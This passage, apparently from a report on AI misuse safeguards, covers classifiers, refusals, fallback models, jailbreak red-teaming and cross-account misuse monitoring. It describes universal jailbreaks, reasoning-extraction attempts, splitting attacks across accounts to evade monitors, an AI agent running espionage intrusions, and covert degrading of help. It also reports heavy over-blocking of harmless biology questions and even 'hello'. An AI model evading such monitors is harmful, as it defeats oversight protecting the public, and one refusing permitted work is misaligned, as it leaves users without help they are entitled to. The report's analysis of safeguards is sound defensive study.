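They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job. The probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%, but it wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, while Flash flagged 14%. The weighted errors are close partly because the weighting counts missed attacks so lightly.

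Google's two-stage version accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Flash. This gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

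With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Only a company that runs the model can use this method, because an API returns text, not activations. A customer who wants extra screening has to use classifiers that read the text.

### What the application receives

Once a classifier flags something, the provider can do several things short of closing the account. The mildest is to steer the model's response by adding instructions to its prompt. Anthropic can do this when a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware.

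Steering can be hard to detect from outside. When Fable 5 came out, it was designed to give weaker help with building advanced AI without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that after fierce criticism from developers, Anthropic changed this to a visible refusal or a switch to another model. The developers had a good case, because a customer who gets a poor answer without notice may spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

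Another option is to hold the answer back until it has been checked. OpenAI delays some streams for extra checks, and if the answer fails them, the request stops and the user sees none of the text. This avoids withdrawing words that someone has already read, but it also makes users who did nothing wrong wait.

A plain block is the easiest response for software to handle, as long as the developer has planned for it. A refusal from Anthropic's classifiers comes with the status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. An application that only looks for error codes will treat it as a successful answer, possibly an empty one. The developer should instead check whether the field `stop_reason` contains the value `refusal`. A second field usually gives one of five categories:

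| Category | What the classifier suspected | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with cyberattacks | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Another breach of the usage policy | No |

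Anthropic charges customers for some refusals so that large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards are more expensive. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. All refusals count towards the customer's rate limit. When a refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and any text the model has already produced.

An application can unexpectedly trigger the classifier's `reasoning_extraction` category by asking a model to write its reasoning in a separate section before it answers. Anthropic recommends no other model for these requests, so the developer has to change the prompt.

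### Fallback to another model

For most other refusals, the customer can use a fallback model. When Fable 5 launched, its fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions never needed it.

The reasoning is that the danger comes from what the newest model can do beyond older ones. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without these classifiers, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks when the classifiers and fallback are on. A user whose harmless question triggers a classifier therefore still gets a good answer, and an attacker gets no more help than from a model already on sale.

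API customers have to turn fallback on. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or list up to three models themselves. If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the fallback model continues from the text already streamed. If the application isn't streaming, the fallback model starts again without the partial answer. The response includes the name of the model that answered.

Automatic fallback has some drawbacks for the customer. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid a likely repeat refusal. One false positive can therefore leave a user with the weaker model for the rest of a session. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. The switch happens only when a classifier blocks a request, not when the main model is overloaded or writes a refusal itself.

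### How well do the screens resist attack?

Providers test their screens by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model with permission. Some also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The most important result is whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak, because it lets an attacker ask many harmful questions without finding a new way past the screens each time.

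Before Fable 5's release, an external bug bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Specialist red-teaming organisations also found none that worked on long tasks in which the model acts on its own. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial period. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. That is a useful minimum standard, but Anthropic can't prepare for new jailbreaks the way it could for public ones.

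AISI experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These results suggest that who does the testing matters more than how many hours they spend. Anthropic's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of its two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty found several with substantial effort and automated tools. Government testers can also have help that a criminal would lack. When the AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse and switch off some protections to test others separately. A jailbreak found this way may be much harder to find without that help. If testers with this much help find no jailbreak, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a bug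 bounty that finds none.

Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions with and without two attacks. The model normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the attacks suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

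People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't real. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, and is working on a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them.

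Under this scale, the same behaviour can be serious one year and trivial the next. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it leaves a provider a lot of room to judge its own failures leniently, so outsiders would need to see the evidence behind each score.

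### Testing the layers separately

Some published results cover only the model's trained refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak evaluations run without the classifiers that protect the product, so real attackers face more obstacles. It also says that its fixed set of prompts came from systems instructed to break earlier GPT models, which makes those models look worse by comparison. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

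A refusal rate for single attempts can also understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore runs another test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

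OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that jailbreak resistance got worse during the development of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but says the change only partly fixed the problem.

An independent test shows why it helps to examine each layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the biology classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every time. Every version refused all the requests when the full production safeguards were on, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the early version relied almost entirely on the classifiers.

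GPT-6.2 improved sharply at keeping its reasoning hidden. Providers hide much of a model's internal reasoning, partly because a competitor could use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts, but from GPT-6.2 Astra in only 0.2%. The attackers adapted to the defences, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But the attackers were OpenAI's own, and the test did not measure how well the model resists requests for help with weapons or hacking.

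Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. How long an attack takes is therefore an important measure of success. Against the cheapest and most recent system in Anthropic's 2026 tests, the only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. That would put off most amateurs, but it is less than a week's work for a professional, so the screen gives the provider little protection if nobody notices the failed attempts.

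## Why are harmless requests blocked, and how often?

A provider that sets a classifier's threshold to let fewer harmful requests through will also block more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the provider needs a better classifier or more information about the sender.

### The safety margin

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin".

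Anthropic explains the idea by placing requests on a line from clearly safe to clearly dangerous. In cybersecurity, a request to build a chain of exploits is at the dangerous end. A request to find flaws in code is ambiguous, and Anthropic wanted the classifiers to block that as well. The margin extends the block to requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

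Blocking a margin of requests that are probably harmless makes it less likely that a dangerous one will slip just under the threshold. It also helps against weak jailbreaks, many of which get only a little way past a classifier. If the margin is wide, the requests they unlock are probably still harmless. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and expected it to frustrate users.

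The block covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and ordinary research sometimes involves dangerous materials. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

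A harmless request can be blocked because the classifier made a mistake or because Anthropic chose to block that kind of request. Better training can fix a mistake, but a deliberate block stays until Anthropic changes its policy. Anthropic doesn't always use "false positive" in the same way. Its account of the safety margin counts deliberate blocks as false positives, whereas its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The narrower definition would leave out many of the blocks users complain about.

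### Why most flags are wrong

Because attacks are rare, most flags from a single classifier are false alarms. A second check can remove most of these. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. That produces 95 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones. If a second check then clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones, about 500 false flags and 90 correct ones remain.

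| Stage | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second check | About 90 | About 500 | 15% |

After the first check, the share of flags that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.00001, so f matters far more than t. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, only about 0.2% of flags would be correct. If t stayed the same, f would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half the flags to be correct.

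In two-stage screening, the second check removes about 49,500 false flags but misses about five more harmful requests. It may do worse in practice, because the two classifiers may misclassify the same requests.

The same classifier can look good or bad depending on whether its wrong flags are counted as a share of harmless requests or as a share of all flags. It would wrongly flag one harmless request in 200, but a team that had to read the flags from the first check would spend nearly all its time on harmless requests. If the provider closed accounts after a single flag, nearly all the people it punished would be innocent.

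### What users met at launch

According to Anthropic's early data, under 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback at launch. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false positives. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had 50 requests, a random fallback on one request in a thousand would affect about 5% of sessions.

But fallbacks mainly affected people who worked in sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, a complaint repeated in The Executive Brief's *Claude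 Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reports in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that essentially every session on his account triggered a fallback on the first turn, including one in which he typed only "hello!". He said the software had not read any files yet. His case doesn't show how common the fault was, but it does show that one customer's rate can be far above the 5% average.

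*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic estimated that another safeguard, which limits help with building advanced AI, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A safeguard that affects so little traffic overall could still disrupt much of an affected organisation's work.

Independent testers found higher rates than Anthropic's because they asked different questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back for roughly 8% of the tasks in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

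*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a smaller test of how often harmless questions are blocked in different subjects. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The tester put them to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran the same questions on Opus 4.8 for comparison.

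| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Half the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, so the 36% isn't an estimate of how often requests are blocked in ordinary use. The sample is also small, and the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject rather than choosing at random.

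The high-school biology result is still hard to dismiss. It's what one would expect from a company that had chosen to block almost all biology, though the tester calls it a misfire. The computer security result is more surprising, given Palmiotti's complaint and Vals AI's figure. The cybersecurity classifier may have reacted more to practical tasks than to textbook questions.

The blocks in the test came back as errors, and the tester warns that a single error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. A tutoring company like the one in the homework example could have used Fable 5 for mathematics with little trouble, but would have needed another model for biology.

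### What has changed since June

In July, Anthropic added a classifier to close a reported jailbreak and said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase. *False Positives* reports that words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook" in a prompt or project file could trigger a block or a fallback. Two of these are common programming terms. "Unsafe" is a keyword in the Rust language, and a "hook" is a place where a developer can attach extra code.

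The later changes reduced the number of blocks. All the figures below come from Anthropic's own measurements.

| Month in 2026 | Reported reduction | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| August | About 85% | Biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, compared with before the update |
| September | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 |
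| November | About 55% | All blocks in early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork then passed much more often, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and notes that the over-blocking had become a running joke by then.

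Anthropic later applied the 85% figure to a narrower group than all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which would not include a virus researcher's requests about their work.

The September figure has a similar problem. Anthropic presents it both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions per session, but these are different measures because an intervention can be correct. Part of the drop also came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but still not in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. That change would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

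The system card for Fable 5.1 has better evidence of improvement. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. This comparison uses real requests and leaves out attacks, so it comes closer to measuring false positives. It still depends on which sessions Anthropic's language model classified as defensive.

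Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If all blocks were in those two groups, an overall fall of 55% would mean that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

The first 60% reduction covers sessions in Claude Code and the second covers blocks in three products, so we can't multiply them to conclude that cybersecurity blocks have fallen by 84% since Fable 5. A relative reduction also doesn't show how many blocks remain. A 55% cut could take a customer from blocks in 5% of sessions to 2.25%, or from 40% to 18%. The November test covered Anthropic's own applications, so a company that builds on the API may see a different change.

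### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Critics of the cybersecurity blocks argue that they do the most harm to the defenders they should protect. To fix a flaw, a defender often has to find it, show that it is real and check that the patch works, and those steps can look like the start of an attack. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the jailbreak that led to the July classifier got Fable to write proofs of concept, which show that a flaw can be exploited. Security teams often use them to understand and fix the flaw. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings and said that the prompts supported defensive work. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

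Attackers can also use other models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, says that a company in Prague reproduced the few cybersecurity results that Anthropic had made verifiable, using a much smaller and cheaper model with better surrounding software. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the reported jailbreak, and every model that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Blocking that behaviour in Fable therefore did very little to hinder attackers, though it inconvenienced defenders.

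The argument is weaker for more advanced attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in a set of open-source projects in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But when Anthropic gave them known crashes in the Firefox browser to turn into working exploits, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. These are Anthropic's tests of its own models, but they support its September decision to let Fable find flaws in source code while continuing to block exploit development.

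Defenders still sometimes need exploits, and some can get past the block through verified access. The case for a wide safety margin is stronger in biology, because Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker help unavailable elsewhere, and a single success could be catastrophic. That risk is a much stronger reason for caution about virology than for blocking unrelated biology questions, such as one about giraffes.

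Anthropic's main reply to its critics is that the margins will narrow as its classifiers improve. The reductions since August support this, but progress can reverse. In June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats, and they did with the July classifier. Margins can also widen when models become more capable. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than it otherwise would have because the model was better at cyberattacks.

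Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the classifiers don't miss more harmful ones as a result. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It had commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Customers notice when a harmless request is blocked, but they can't easily check how robust the safeguards are because they have no way to count the harmful requests that get through.

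## How is misuse found that no single request shows?

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss harm spread over many exchanges. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone might come from a system administrator.

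In April 2026, Anthropic found a much larger case. A China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented people chatted with at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange.

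To find this kind of misuse, providers analyse many requests together, over time and across accounts. This cross-request monitoring matters more as models take on longer tasks, because some serious risks may then show only across several interactions, as OpenAI points out in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

### How weak evidence adds up

An invented example shows why it helps to look at requests together. Suppose that one in a million API users is an attacker, and that attackers are 1.3 times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. The provider learns almost nothing from one such request, because it raises the odds that the user is an attacker from 1 in a million to 1.3 in a million. But each further request of that kind multiplies the odds by 1.3, so after n requests they are 1.3ⁿ in a million.

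| Requests considered together | Odds multiplied by about | Probability that the sender is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.00013% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.0014% |
| 40 | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| 53 | 1.1 million | 52% |

Forty requests on one account raise the probability of misuse to about 3.5%. That is too low to justify closing the account, since about 28 of every 29 people with the same record would be innocent, but it is a good reason for someone to take a closer look.

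If the attacker instead sends ten requests from each of four accounts, and the provider doesn't know that the accounts belong together, the odds for each account rise only about 14-fold and none stands out. If the provider can link the accounts, it can count all forty requests and the probability returns to 3.5%. Much of the effort in cross-request monitoring therefore goes into identifying which accounts belong together.

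The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but real ones aren't. A security consultant who asks one question about remote access will probably ask dozens more as part of the job, so the later questions add little evidence. If forty related requests provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the odds rise 14-fold instead of 36,000-fold. A provider that ignored this would investigate many consultants doing ordinary work.

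### From logs to an investigation

The provider first needs a record of past requests. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5 because detection depends on comparing data across time and accounts, as it explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

The simplest way to group the records is by account. To link different accounts, a provider can look for shared payment methods, network addresses, timing or wording. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one account belonging to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent, but the agency had registered them all within ten weeks and hosted them on the same infrastructure.

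Any one of these traits can mislead. Everyone at a university may share a few network addresses, and thousands of developers may copy the same prompt from a tutorial. A match on several traits is much better evidence.

A large provider has far too many conversations for people to read, and many contain private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool that Anthropic built to deal with both problems. A model writes a short description of each conversation, covering details such as its topic and leaving out private information. The software groups conversations whose descriptions have similar meanings. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it, so analysts can see what people are doing without reading their messages.

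In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the tool discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose summary reveals private information. Anthropic turns off both protections when it looks for misuse, because it needs to identify particular accounts. A few authorised staff can then trace the results to those accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Staff therefore don't see most conversations, but users under suspicion get much less privacy. Even the protected summaries may leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract it.

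In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also helped Anthropic find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

The tool can also reveal the classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but missed translations of sexually explicit text.

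Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme request, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. It also can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. When Tamkin and colleagues described it, Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone, since a suspicious group may include innocent people.

Investigators check these leads against other evidence. Anthropic compares its own data with industry reports and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Some leads come from outside the company, such as a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner that led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian content every day for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

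Companies also need to exchange findings, because each provider sees only the requests that reach its own systems. An attacker who divides work among four providers gets much the same benefit as one who uses four unlinked accounts. In the dating-app case, other companies' models edited the pictures and suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired. Anthropic passed the relevant details to those companies.

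### Can monitoring stop an attack in progress?

Much of this analysis happens after the model has answered. But in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a system that compares requests across accounts as they arrive. They first built an attack that divided hacking exercises among many accounts. A standard monitor, which looked at one conversation at a time, caught this attack a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

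A new monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a request scores high enough, or enough evidence builds up in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and checks whether they belong to one attack. The monitor rarely uses this last step, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55%, with each wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations and the standard one about 9%.

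This is a worthwhile improvement, but the error rates are still too high for a large provider. Attackers are also likely to be much rarer in real traffic than in the simulation, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months attacking it. They found weaknesses that led to changes in the design. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the people behind them tend to reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts.

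Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that attackers who split up a task could often get past monitors that track many requests.

### Cyberattacks run with AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code as an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps with little supervision. The group's own software kept track of each attack and gave separate copies of Claude small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

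The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The sustained activity eventually led to its discovery. At the operation's peak, the group's software sent several requests a second, faster than a person could by hand.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier.

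Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, lone activists and criminal groups were using similar methods. Three of the cases give an idea of the range:

- A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. It saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so its agents could resume an attack later.
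- A lone French-speaking activist pursued 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got inside at least 14.

Anthropic explains much more about what these attackers did than about how it noticed them. It says it disrupted each operation, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

Anthropic found no attackers using its Fable or Mythos models for these cyberattacks, which were run with older models that have weaker cybersecurity safeguards. The stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Anthropic would also have found none if attackers using the newer models had hidden their activity better.

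### Distillation through many accounts

A company that wants to distil a competitor's model needs a very large number of answers, and it can avoid attention by collecting them through many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account. The campaigns lasted weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, so a busy developer could easily have sent that many in the same time.

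Individual prompts in a distillation attack can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

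Anthropic traced the campaigns to the three companies using network addresses and data attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies confirmed they had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

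Anthropic responded by building classifiers for distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which the fraudsters had often exploited. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

The figures it published in September were much larger:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
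|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new total |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not included | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not included | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The table doesn't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic strengthened its detection during the year. Some of the increase may come from campaigns it would have missed before.

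Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Moonshot's activity would have been harder to spot from any single account. In one ten-day period, it secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day. Real customers wrote the requests, so the content probably looked normal too.

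A research team testing a model on a benchmark also sends thousands of similar prompts, so volume and repetition don't prove distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its article in February.

Other organisations have made similar accusations. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter of 12 February 2026 that Chinese companies were using third-party services to get round its access restrictions and distil its models.

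In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies warned that the companies spread their activity across providers and platforms so that no single one would detect it. They advised providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to compare activity with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The advisory makes Anthropic's account more credible, although the agencies probably relied on US AI companies for some of their evidence.

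### Stolen API keys

Grouping requests by account can be misleading when an API key has been stolen, because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's. If a business sends thousands of harmless requests a day, a few dozen suspicious ones may not change its overall record much. The provider may have to look for a sudden change in the account's activity instead.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court, alleging that they had used stolen credentials to misuse its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139, whose members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. They used the credentials to enter accounts with AI services, altered what the services could do and sold access to others. Buyers used this access to make sexual images, including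 non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

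Microsoft didn't explain how it first noticed the theft, but the lawsuit produced more evidence. After the website was seized, some members blamed one another, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers with accusations. One email claimed that a service connected to the network had more than 3,500 users.

By 2026 attackers were also using stolen keys to run cyberattacks at the key owners' expense. In one case described by Anthropic, criminals stole a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between several, which helped the traffic blend in with the owners' own.

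Anthropic says that the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not break into Anthropic's own. A customer whose key leaks can end up paying for an attack that appears to come from its account.

### How much do these cases prove?

The cases are good evidence that providers detect some misuse that would look harmless in a single request, but they don't show how much misuse providers miss. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and nobody outside the company can tell whether those accounts belonged to most of the attackers on its service or to a small fraction of them.

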